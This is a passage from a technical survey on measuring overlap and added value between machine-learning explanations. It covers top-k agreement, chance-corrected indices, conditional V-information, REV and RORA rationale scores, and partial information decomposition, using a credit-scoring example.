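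All the top-k measures ignore whatever lies below the cut-off, so a feature that drops from fifth to sixth place counts as completely missing. Rank agreement is harsher still. If LIME had moved SHAP's fifth feature to the top and left the other four in order, the lists would contain the same five features but have a rank agreement of zero. Krishna and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted version,

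(1/k) Σ (1 − |difference in rank| / k)

summed over the shared features, which gives 0.68 in this case. Rank-biased overlap, one of the measures in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), compares the top feature, then the top two, then the top three and so on, with the most weight on the top of the lists.

### Correcting for chance

Two lists of five features, drawn at random from 20, share 5²/20 = 1.25 features on average. Chance alone therefore produces a feature agreement of 0.25. (The match with the Jaccard index in the table is a coincidence, because random lists have an average Jaccard index of about 0.15.) Kuncheva's index, the other widely accepted measure, puts chance at 0 and a perfect match at 1. With t for the total number of features,

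(m·t − k²) / (k(t − k)) = (2 × 20 − 25) / (5 × 15) = 0.20

Random lists of this size share two or more features about 37% of the time, so a value of 0.20 for one applicant is very weak evidence that the methods agree. An average of 0.20 over several hundred applicants would be much stronger evidence.

Correcting for chance matters most when the lists cover most of the features. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes that a large k can inflate the Jaccard index. Feature agreement is inflated in the same way in one of Krishna and colleagues' tests, which used the top five of only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists have an average agreement of 0.71. Krishna and colleagues treated agreement below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, but an agreement of 0.75 is only about 0.13 after correcting for chance.

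Kuncheva's index assumes that every feature is equally likely to reach the top five. In a real credit model, a few features may dominate nearly every explanation. Two methods can then produce similar lists because both identify the features that matter to the model in general, even if neither has found what mattered for this applicant. A stricter baseline compares one applicant's SHAP list with other applicants' LIME lists. If agreement is 0.60 for the same applicant and 0.55 for different ones, very little of the overlap is specific to the individual applicant.

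Methods that rely on random sampling can give different lists each time they run, which also limits how closely two methods can agree in practice. If two runs of SHAP have an agreement of only 0.70, then an agreement of 0.65 between SHAP and LIME is about as high as anyone could expect. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, which studies variation between runs, argues that the choice of metric and baseline determines whether such variation shows up.

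### The disagreement study

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six attribution methods. Two of these, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates the shares by sampling), change the input and observe the output. The other four use the model's gradients, which are the slopes of its output with respect to its input. They used the COMPAS data, which contains risk scores for 4,937 criminal defendants, as well as the German Credit data, news articles and photographs.

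For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, so one method's ranking was partly the reverse of the other's. Agreement was even lower on news text, where the features are words and most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11. Some pairs of gradient methods agreed much better than others. For example, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

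On photographs, the units being scored made a large difference to agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each image, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The methods differ too, so this isn't a clean test of the units, but a few large regions leave much less room for disagreement than thousands of pixels.

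Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, to compare pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the two explanations or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value, in 7.0%.

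In 33% of cases, participants' reason was that they considered one method inherently better because of its theory or publication date. In 32%, one explanation fitted their intuition, and in 23% they thought that LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data. These reasons had little to do with testing the explanations against the model. Of the 19 people who described their own work, 14 had run into disagreements between explanations in that work. Seven of the 14 used rules of thumb or a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or are unsure what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

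The sample is small, but if receivers resolve conflicts between explanations by trusting the more reputable method, a second explanation that conflicts with SHAP may add nothing in practice, even when it is the better one.

### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two explanation methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices. These are the value function (how a method treats unknown features), the baseline (the reference input from which it measures contributions), the path from the baseline to the actual input, and the perturbation distribution (the altered inputs on which it tests the model).

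In a linear model, the baseline can determine whether a feature's share is positive or negative. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the score for every $1,000 in the account. For the applicant with $4,000, balance gets a share of +0.04 if the baseline is an empty account, but −0.06 if the baseline is an average balance of $10,000. Both shares are correct, and we learn nothing about the model from the difference between them. According to Sarpong and Commey, changing the baseline from zero to the mean can flip the sign that Integrated Gradients gives to most features.

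They propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks turn up no difference that could account for it.

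Even the first step can catch serious mistakes. If one attribution explains the probability of repayment and the other explains the probability of default, every sign flips and sign agreement is zero, even though the two contain the same information.

The protocol requires details that many studies leave out, so Sarpong and Commey also offer a ten-item reporting checklist. Seven items identify the explanation: the model and output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling design, the mathematical guarantees, and the approximation error. The other three are a check that the attribution depends on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes.

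Applied strictly, their principle would rule out most comparisons between SHAP and LIME, because the methods differ by design. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn about the model from the disagreement, but too strict for someone choosing a second explanation, who may want one because it answers a different question.

#### GRANITE

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, go a step further and look for regions of the data where two explanations agree. They attribute disagreement to how methods treat interactions between features and how they treat features that depend on each other. Their example is the model

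f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A method that averages over the other features gives X₁ an effect of zero, because +3X₁ and −3X₁ cancel out. A method that credits X₁ with the whole interaction gives it 3X₁X₂. But if the evaluator looks only at cases where X₂ = 1, both methods give 3X₁, and where X₂ = −1, both give −3X₁. Similarly, X₄ tends to be higher when X₃ is 1, so methods that take this dependence into account credit X₄ with some of X₃'s effect. Separating the cases by X₃ removes that difference.

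GRANITE finds such regions automatically. For explanations φ₁ and φ₂, the disagreement in a region is the average over its cases of

Σᵢ ℓ(φ₁(i) − φ₂(i))

where i runs over the features and ℓ is, for example, the square. The algorithm tries many ways to split the data on one feature, recomputes both explanations within each half, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It then splits the halves in the same way until it reaches a set depth or the regions become too small, and finally undoes any splits that achieved too little.

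Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. They compared ICE curves with their average, the partial dependence plot. After one level of splits, 30% of the original disagreement remained, after two levels 12%, and after three levels 4%. The regions also made sense, with rentals peaking in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Across 12 combinations of models and explanation pairs, three levels of splits left between 2% and 16% of the disagreement. The method works best when effects change abruptly, since smooth changes may require so many regions that nobody can interpret them.

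The regions show an evaluator what the second explanation was adding. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, the partial dependence plot was flat but the ICE curves sloped up or down. A split at X₃ = 0 would separate the rising curves from the falling ones, and within each half the average would almost exactly match the individual curves. The description of the regions would then give the receiver the information that the ICE curves had added.

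### Correlated features with different names

In the worked example, age probably rises with years in the current job, and loan amount with monthly payment. When two features carry nearly the same information, one method may credit the first and another method the second. The two lists then look complementary, but a receiver who knows that the features are correlated learns little from the second list.

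*Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (Bommert and Rahnenführer, 2020) points out that most similarity measures count almost identical features as different just because they have different names. It recommends a measure that treats highly similar features as exchangeable. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses a simpler method on two of its datasets, grouping features with an absolute correlation above 0.7 and counting agreement by group.

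Suppose both pairs in the example pass that threshold and no others do. The 20 features become 18 groups, and the lists share four of their five groups instead of two of their five features. Agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.80, and the chance-corrected value from 0.20 to

(4 × 18 − 25) / (5 × 13) = 0.72

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) notes that grouping can give inaccurate results if the groups are wrong or if the relationships are more complex than simple correlation. Whether correlated features are exchangeable also depends on the target. For example, loan amount and monthly payment may be correlated across applicants while the model uses only one of them. If the receiver has to predict what happens when only the monthly payment changes, it needs to know which of the two the model uses, and grouping would hide that.

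### Identical lists from methods that answer different questions

The opposite error is to treat matching lists as repetition when the methods measure different things. For example, a well-paid applicant might have $40,000 in her account, past the point where a higher balance starts to lower the score. SHAP might give balance (−), income (+) and age (+). A gradient method, with the features on a common scale, might give the same features and signs in the same order. Every measure in the table would then equal 1.

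Yet only the gradient's minus sign means that her score would rise if her balance were slightly lower. A negative SHAP share could occur whether that change would raise or lower her score, as the question matrix showed. So the gradient list adds the direction of change even though the two lists are identical.

Training can also produce high agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to a model's training objective. For a model trained that way, two matching attributions may well be redundant, but the match is poor evidence that either is right. More generally, as *XALIGN* stresses, agreement does not show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid.

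### Comparing a rule, a text and a heatmap

These measures need two lists of features. If the explanations take different forms, such as a rule and a counterfactual or a text and a heatmap, the evaluator first has to convert them to a common form, and each conversion loses information.

The simplest conversion keeps only the features that each explanation mentions. Suppose one explanation is the exact rule that the bank rejects applicants with a balance under $14,000 and an income under $62,000, and the other is a counterfactual in which raising the balance to $14,000 leads to approval. The feature sets are {balance, income} and {balance}, so the Jaccard index is 0.50, even though the counterfactual adds nothing for someone who has the exact rule. A faulty counterfactual in which $10,000 is enough has the same feature set as the correct one, {balance}, so the Jaccard index between them is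 1, even though they give incompatible advice.

*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) compares rules with SHAP by averaging the SHAP importance of the features the rules use, ignoring the rules' thresholds. For the applicant with $4,000, the shares were −0.15 for balance and −0.05 for income. If importance means the absolute share, a rule about balance alone would score 0.15, while a rule about both features would score only 0.10, even though it has more in common with the attribution.

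*XALIGN* displays rules and attributions together, and the user compares them by eye. In its weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event appeared in many rules but had little effect in the attributions, because a rule count includes splits that affect very few cases, while an attribution reflects how much the prediction changes. Both can be right, so a low overlap score here would mostly reflect the difference between counting rules and measuring effects.

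Even explanations of the same type may need conversion. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) reduced the outputs of five attribution methods to the 20 most important tokens (words or pieces of words) in each text. The average Jaccard index was 0.27, and individual pairs ranged from 0.036 to 0.529. These figures come from only five texts, one per medical category. The conversion discards the tokens' order and signs. It also seems to have shortened some of the lists, perhaps because repeated words counted only once. An index of 0.529 corresponds to 9 shared tokens out of 17, but two full lists of 20 would contain at least 20 different tokens. Without the true lengths, readers can't calculate the overlap expected by chance.

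Heatmaps are usually converted to sets by marking every pixel above a threshold, and the Jaccard index of the marked areas is called "intersection over union". *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) used this measure to compare heatmaps of 2,430 chest X-rays before and after further training of three image classifiers. With the attribution method LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.777 for the classifier InceptionV3 and 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, a related method, the order reversed, with 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201. An overlap score for heatmaps therefore needs to be reported with the attribution method, and preferably the threshold.

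An evaluator could compare a heatmap with a text by outlining the region the text mentions and measuring how much it overlaps with the pixels the heatmap marks. If the text is "cloudy patch in the lower left lung, no fluid", the outline keeps only "lower left lung". A heatmap cannot show "cloudy patch" or "no fluid", so those parts are probably the main reason to offer the text too. A high overlap would make the text look redundant only because the outline leaves out most of what the text adds.

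Another option is to put both explanations into words and compare the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents their meaning. The standard measure, which researchers also use to match SAE features, is the cosine similarity of the two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can be high for "she needs $14,000" and "she is $10,000 short", which are about the same thing but share hardly any words. But it may also be very high for "balance lowered her score" and "balance raised her score", which contradict each other but are about the same thing and differ by only one word. How well text similarity tracks shared information therefore needs to be measured.

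### What an overlap score can justify

A high score, after chance correction and over many cases, is a good reason to inspect a pair of explanations for repetition. The evaluator can check whether both answer the same question for the receiver and, if so, consider dropping one or keeping it only as a check on the other. If the score is low, the evaluator needs to apply Sarpong and Commey's protocol and look for correlated features. If the difference remains after both steps, the explanations may be complementary or contradictory, or one may be irrelevant, but the score cannot show which.

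Feature agreement also cannot measure added value, because added value depends on the target. In the worked example, feature agreement between the SHAP and LIME lists is 0.40 whatever the target. The LIME list adds nothing to the SHAP list for naming the feature with the largest SHAP share, but it could add a lot for predicting whether a slightly longer loan would raise or lower the score, since its weights approximate the model's slopes near the applicant.

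## Measuring what a second explanation adds to predictions of the model

Measuring added value directly requires a target and a receiver who tries to predict it. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often train a program to make the predictions. The program must be limited, because a perfect reasoner with enough background knowledge gains nothing from any explanation.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

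Guo and colleagues express their theorem as an equation. Let X be the features, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z an explanation, and let R be the best average score that an ideal agent can reach with the information in brackets. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the answer they are trying to guess, the new signal can't be more useful than the original. An ideal agent can compute Z from X and Ŷ, so those two are at least as useful as all three together. An agent with all three can ignore Z, so all three are at least as useful as X and Ŷ, and the two scores must be equal. The argument holds for any number of explanations, so a second one also adds zero. Guo and colleagues note as a corollary that if the features include everything the model uses, even the prediction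 adds nothing.

The proof assumes that the agent knows how features, predictions and answers are related. When the target is the model's own behaviour, this means knowing the model, and without that knowledge an explanation can help even a perfect reasoner. Suppose an agent has the applicant's form and her score of 0.42, but thinks the bank may be using either of two models. One would approve her with a balance of $14,000 and the other only with $20,000. From the counterfactual "raise your balance to $14,000", the agent learns that the bank uses the first model. No one could have derived that counterfactual from the form and the score alone, because the method that found it also ran the model on other inputs.

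Explanations can also help a receiver who has all the information but can't make full use of it. Guo and colleagues describe a "misinformed" agent, which works from a blurred version of the features, and a "misoptimizing" agent, which has the right beliefs but makes random errors when choosing what to do. SHAP might help the misinformed agent, because a few scores are probably easier to relate to the outcome than the whole form is.

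A positive result therefore requires a receiver who lacks some of the inputs, doesn't know the model, or has limited reasoning ability. The evaluator has to decide which of these applies before measuring.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) count only the information that a chosen family of predictors, V, can extract. V might be all logistic regressions, or all neural networks of a certain design. Their motivating example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In ordinary information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, even though they are useless to anyone without the key.

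For a target T and an explanation E, the uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family can achieve:

H_V(T | E) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | E)

where f(T | E) is the probability that f gives to the true answer. V-information is the reduction in that loss:

I_V(E → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | E)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss without the explanation. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it is proportional to the variance that the regression explains. Conditional V-information then measures something familiar to most statisticians, the extra variance explained when they add a second set of variables.

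Computation can create V-information but not mutual information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans, but it makes the information usable. An explanation method likewise makes information usable when it runs a complex model many times and returns a short result. Xu and colleagues require the family to include predictors that ignore the extra input, so V-information is never negative.

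Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several sources of information. With explanations as the sources, it gives

I_V(E₂ → T | E₁) = H_V(T | E₁) − H_V(T | E₁, E₂)

This is the added-value formula again, with the best predictor in V as the receiver.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues studied what the layers of a language model add to the words themselves. Researchers often study this with a probe, a small predictor trained to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. The usual practice was to train one probe on a layer and another on a baseline, such as a fixed list of numbers for each word, and subtract the baseline's score from the layer's.

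That subtraction can mislead. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the baseline does well on its own. A layer that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", would score below the baseline, even though it would contain the information the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the layer together. The difference between the two probes' scores estimates conditional V-information.

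Conditional probing led to different conclusions than plain subtraction. In the language model ELMo, plain subtraction measured 0.20 bits of information about part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from information that the baseline already supplied. In another model, RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that later layers lose information about part of speech. Conditional probing showed that the lost information is mostly available from the baseline.

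The same method works for explanations if the first explanation takes the place of the baseline and the second takes the place of the layer:

1. Choose questions about the model, such as whether a given edit would reverse its decision, and run the model to get the answers.
2. Compute both explanations for every case and convert them into inputs that a predictor can read.
3. Set some of the cases aside for testing.
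4. Train one predictor on the question and the first explanation, and a second predictor of the same kind on the question and both explanations.
5. Compute each predictor's average loss on the test cases, and subtract the second predictor's loss from the first's.

Hewitt and colleagues keep the two predictors the same size by filling the empty slot in the first with zeros.

### A worked example with 1 bit of uncertainty

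Suppose half of the edits to a set of loan forms would flip the model's decision, and a predictor can't tell which ones from the edits alone. The initial uncertainty is then 1 bit. The right-hand column of the table converts each loss into the share of correct answers for a predictor whose confidence is the same every time and matches its accuracy.

| What the predictor has | Average loss | Correct answers |
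|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.00 bit | 50% |
| First explanation | 0.60 bits | 85% |
| Second explanation | 0.50 bits | 89% |
| Both | 0.45 bits | 91% |

On its own, the second explanation is worth 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits. For a predictor that already has the first, it adds only 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 bits. In the reverse order, the first explanation is worth 0.40 bits alone but adds 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05 after the second. The separate values sum to 0.90 bits, while the pair is worth 0.55, so much of what the two provide must overlap. (Splitting that overlap into shared and joint parts takes further measures.)

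Subtracting the separate scores would give 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 bits for the second explanation, which is too low, and −0.10 bits for the first. An evaluator might conclude from the negative number that the first explanation adds nothing to the second, but it still adds 0.05 bits.

These are averages, and individual cases can vary widely. If the first predictor gives the true answer a probability of 0.60 and the second gives it 0.80, the gain is log₂(0.80/0.60) = 0.42 bits. In another case the probability might fall from 0.80 to 0.50, a loss of 0.68 bits. The cases with the largest losses can show where the second explanation misleads the predictor.

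Log loss treats all questions as equally important. If some mistakes cost much more than others, a payoff-based score is more suitable.

### REV and the problem of restated answers

The best-developed use of conditional V-information on explanations is evaluating rationales, the reasons a person or a language model writes for an answer. A rationale can make the answer easy to guess just by repeating it. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures what a rationale adds to a "vacuous" one, which only combines the question and the answer into a statement. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

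With y for the answer, r for the rationale and b for the vacuous one,

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

where g and g′ are two language models that Chen and colleagues train to produce the answer from those inputs. In effect, the vacuous rationale is the first explanation and the real rationale is the second. A score near zero means that the rationale adds nothing, and a negative score means that it makes the answer less likely.

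The scores matched several things researchers already knew or suspected. Human-written rationales averaged 0.79 on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, but only 0.24 on CoS-E, an earlier set with known quality problems. They averaged 0.08 on e-SNLI, where many rationales follow a template such as "A implies B". Chen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate rationales from four sources for 230 ECQA questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers, while two earlier measures based on accuracy swapped two of the sources. REV also agreed with human judgements 80% of the time on whether each of 250 rationales by the language model GPT-3 supported the answer.

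REV doesn't measure whether the answer is right or whether the rationale is true. The language models GPT-3 and LaMDA answered 77% and 59% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, but their rationales had similar average REV scores, 0.92 and 0.99. Both models usually wrote rationales that supported whatever answer they gave.

#### RORA's objection

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, argue that REV fails when the vacuous rationale gives the answer away. The first predictor then has almost no uncertainty left, so even an excellent rationale has little to add. They tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, with human-written facts as the genuine rationales and three kinds of artificial ones. The two measures use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

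| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus a sentence stating the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer as one statement | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The sentence stating the answer, alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Under REV, the bare answer scores highest and the human-written facts score lowest. Under RORA, the facts score about the same with or without the answer attached, and well above the two empty rationales.

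RORA does this in three stages. First, Jiang and colleagues train a small model to guess the answer from the rationale alone. They assume that this model can learn only shortcuts, so they use Integrated Gradients to find the words it relies on and treat those words as leaks. Next, another model rewrites the leaking words to suit each possible answer, so that the resulting versions of the rationale leak wrong answers as well as the right one. Finally, they train the main predictor on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. The score is how much better this predictor does than one given only the question.

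They also asked people to rate rationales that four language models generated for 229 questions. RORA's scores for individual rationales correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a large improvement, but the correlation is still modest.

The objection is strongest when every question has the same few possible answers. On ECQA, where each question has its own options, REV scored the genuine rationales well above the empty ones, as RORA did. But Jiang and colleagues found another weakness in REV. A rationale that only restated the question scored 0.436, higher than the human-written rationales scored in their tests on either dataset.

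RORA's remedy is suited to testing whether a rationale gives real reasons, but less suited to measuring added value. It removes whatever a small model can easily exploit, yet a loan applicant benefits from information that is easy to use. When the target is the model's behaviour, a simpler way to handle explanations that restate the answer is to ask about inputs other than the one explained. "The model rejected you" reveals the answer for the original form but helps little in predicting which edits would lead to approval.

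### A text with its own set of examples

REV and RORA each score one text at a time. Kanehira and Harada's system pairs a short statement with ten example images, and they designed the two to work together. Their reasoner, the network that recovers the classifier's output from the pair, takes a weighted vote over the categories of the example images. Images that resemble the one in question get more weight. An image counts toward its category only if it matches the statement, for example by showing a bird with a white throat. Otherwise, its weight goes to the answer "unknown".

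Kanehira and Harada tested whether the statement and the images in each pair belong together. They generated several pairs for the same image, with statements about the same kind of attribute, such as different throat colours. They then combined each set of images with every statement and checked which statement made the reasoner most confident in the classifier's answer. The set's own statement did so more often than in a baseline that used the same images for every statement. The advantage was larger for birds than for photographs rated for attractiveness, perhaps because "color harmony" is harder to relate to an image's appearance than throat colour.

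A second experiment tested how much the matching matters by having the system choose the images without access to the statement. The reasoner's agreement with the bird classifier fell from 59.8% to 20.1%, and for the photographs it fell from 73.8% to 62.0%.

These results show that well-matched halves work better than badly matched ones, but not how much one half adds to the other. The reasoner can't vote without images, so its score for the statement alone would be zero by design. A fairer test would train one new predictor on the images alone and another on the images and the statement. This would also avoid relying on a reasoner that Kanehira and Harada trained together with the networks that produce the explanations. That joint training could have produced explanations that follow conventions no other receiver could use.

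### The choice of predictor

Changing the family of predictors can move the added value from zero to its maximum. Suppose an evaluator studies many linear models and asks whether raising a feature would raise the score. The first explanation gives the feature's SHAP share and how far its value is above or below average. In a linear model, those two numbers determine the direction, since the score would rise if their signs match and fall if they differ. The second explanation gives the direction directly.

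A small decision tree can learn the rule about signs from the first explanation, so the second adds nothing. Logistic regression only adds up its inputs, so it can't learn the rule. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, logistic regression does no better than a coin toss with the first explanation, and the second adds one bit.

Each result is correct for its own receiver. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the information is encoded, and recommend choosing it for reasons outside the experiment. For explanations, the natural basis for the choice is what the intended receiver can do. Someone who will glance at a chart is closer to the logistic regression, and an analyst with a spreadsheet is closer to the tree. An evaluator who isn't sure can report results for both.

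Scores from different predictors are not directly comparable, even when the rankings agree. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the language model T5 with DeBERTa inside RORA, the score for the human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381, while the score for the bare answer stayed close to zero.

### Keeping the test separate from the explanation

In many experiments, the receiver predicts the model's output on the same input that the explanation describes. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained "agent" models to imitate two language models that check facts and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some agents received only the text, while others also received an explanation that marked the text's most important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. The explanations raised the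 agents' F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by up to 7.9 points, and pairs of phrases helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons.

Sun and colleagues supplied explanations during testing as well as training. They argued that this was safe because highlights, unlike free text, contain only what is already in the input. But the choice of words to highlight may depend on the model's output. A method that highlighted the first word whenever the model answered "true" and the last word whenever it answered "false" would explain nothing, but an agent would quickly learn to infer the answer from the highlight's position. Real methods are less crude, but part of the gain could still come from such patterns.

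Explaining the original form and testing on edited copies avoids most of the problem. A counterfactual can still reveal an answer if one of the edits makes the change it names. If the counterfactual is "raise your balance to $14,000", an edit that raises the balance to exactly $14,000 only tests whether the predictor can copy. The evaluator can exclude such edits or report them separately. All edited copies of one applicant's form should also stay together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the predictor can learn about an applicant during training and use that knowledge in the test, which makes both explanations look less useful than they are.

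### How many cases the comparison needs

With too few cases, almost any explanation can seem to predict the model's answers perfectly. A list of SHAP values, for example, is usually unique to one applicant. If an evaluator estimates information by counting how often each answer follows each explanation, every explanation has occurred only once and seems to determine the answer. The first explanation then appears to remove the whole bit of uncertainty, leaving nothing for the second to add. Guo and colleagues describe the same problem for their ideal agent. To address it, they group similar inputs and similar explanations into clusters, and accept a grouping only if the agent's score on the training data is at most 0.01 above its score on separate test data.

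Training a predictor and testing it on new cases avoids the false perfection but leaves sampling error. Suppose the gains for individual cases in the 1-bit example have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits. About 115 test cases would make the gain of 0.15 bits twice its standard error, but the gain of 0.05 bits would need about 1,000. Too little training data causes a different error. A predictor with more inputs overfits more easily, so the estimated added value can be negative even though the true V-information is never negative.

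Small errors of this kind appear even in careful work. In theory, conditional probing never scores a layer lower than subtraction does, since a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. Yet for ELMo's first layer and sentiment classification, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits from conditional probing and 0.18 from subtraction.

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error that typically halves when the number of cases quadruples. Because this limit covers the worst case, it is too loose for small gains. If the predictors never give any answer a probability below 1%, the limit for 1,000 cases at 95% confidence is larger than 1 bit, the entire uncertainty in the example. A more practical check is to repeat the experiment with the second explanations shuffled among applicants. Any gain that remains after shuffling can't come from what those explanations reveal about individual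 cases.

Comparisons between targets need one more adjustment, because a gain of 0.15 bits means more when the initial uncertainty is smaller. If 10% of edits flip the decision, the initial uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and a gain of 0.15 bits removes about a third of it. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by dividing mutual information by the entropy of the target. Their target is whether a language model took its answer from a supplied text or from memory, or which of two texts it used.

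Neither framework measures what a second explanation adds, because both score each explanation method by itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that includes both frameworks, describes highlights, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning as complementary perspectives on a model. Conditional probing could test whether they are complementary by training predictors on one form of explanation and then on two.

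### Trained predictors in place of people

Researchers usually use a trained agent because it can stand in for a person at much lower cost. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein cite Pruthi and colleagues, who found that results from such agents correlate strongly with those from human studies. That supports using agents to compare single explanations, but it doesn't show that people and agents gain equally from a second one. An agent can train on thousands of explained cases and learn when to ignore the second explanation, whereas a person may see only a handful and may find two explanations harder to follow than one.

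Another option is to give the explanations to a general language model without any special training. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B explanations showing one to five SAE features and had it judge whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Compared with having no features, one or two brought no measurable gain in accuracy. Three raised accuracy by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04.

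In the same experiment, the ideal agent's benefit levelled off after three features, so the fourth and fifth contained almost no new information. Qwen3-14B still seems to have gained slightly from them, perhaps because repetition made the pattern easier to notice. If people respond the same way, an explanation that is redundant for an ideal reasoner could still help them.

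## Separating shared, unique and joint information

Two pairs of explanations can have the same added value for different reasons. Suppose an evaluator studies many linear credit models, and the target is whether a higher balance would raise an applicant's score. The answer is yes half the time, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit.

In one pair, the first explanation is accurate but irrelevant, and the second gives the model's slope for balance. The second adds 1 bit, and would be worth just as much on its own. In another pair, the first explanation gives the sign of balance's SHAP share, and the second shows whether the applicant's balance is above or below average. In a linear model, the two signs together determine the answer:

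| Balance's SHAP share | Applicant's balance | Would a higher balance raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above average | Yes |
| Positive | Below average | No |
| Negative | Above average | No |
| Negative | Below average | Yes |

If the four rows are equally common, either explanation alone leaves the target at 50:50, so it provides 0 bits of information. Together, the two explanations determine the target. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or", because the target depends only on whether the two inputs differ. The second explanation again adds 1 bit, but this time it is uninformative without the first.

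### Four parts and three equations

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits what two explanations reveal about a target into four parts. Shared information is available from either explanation alone. Each explanation may also have unique information, which the other lacks. Synergy is available only from the two together. In the form that Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, use for two sources, the parts add up to ordinary mutual information:

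I(T; E₁) = shared + unique₁

I(T; E₂) = shared + unique₂

I(T; E₁, E₂) = shared + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives the added value of the second explanation:

I(T; E₂ | E₁) = unique₂ + synergy

So one added-value number combines unique information, which only the second explanation provides, with synergy, which only the two explanations together provide. The whole bit is unique information in the slope example and synergy in the XOR example.

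Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives another useful result:

shared − synergy = I(T; E₁) + I(T; E₂) − I(T; E₁, E₂)

This difference is the interaction information that Kanehira and Harada maximised, with the opposite sign, so their training rewarded synergy and penalised shared information.

Three equations can't determine four unknowns. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) describes two standard test cases that illustrate this. In terms of the loan example, the target is the model's decisions on two edited forms, A and B, with each decision as unpredictable as a coin toss. In one case, the first explanation determines the decision on form A and the second determines the one on form B. In the other, each explanation alone determines the decision on form A, but the decision on form B can be determined only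 from the two together, as in XOR.

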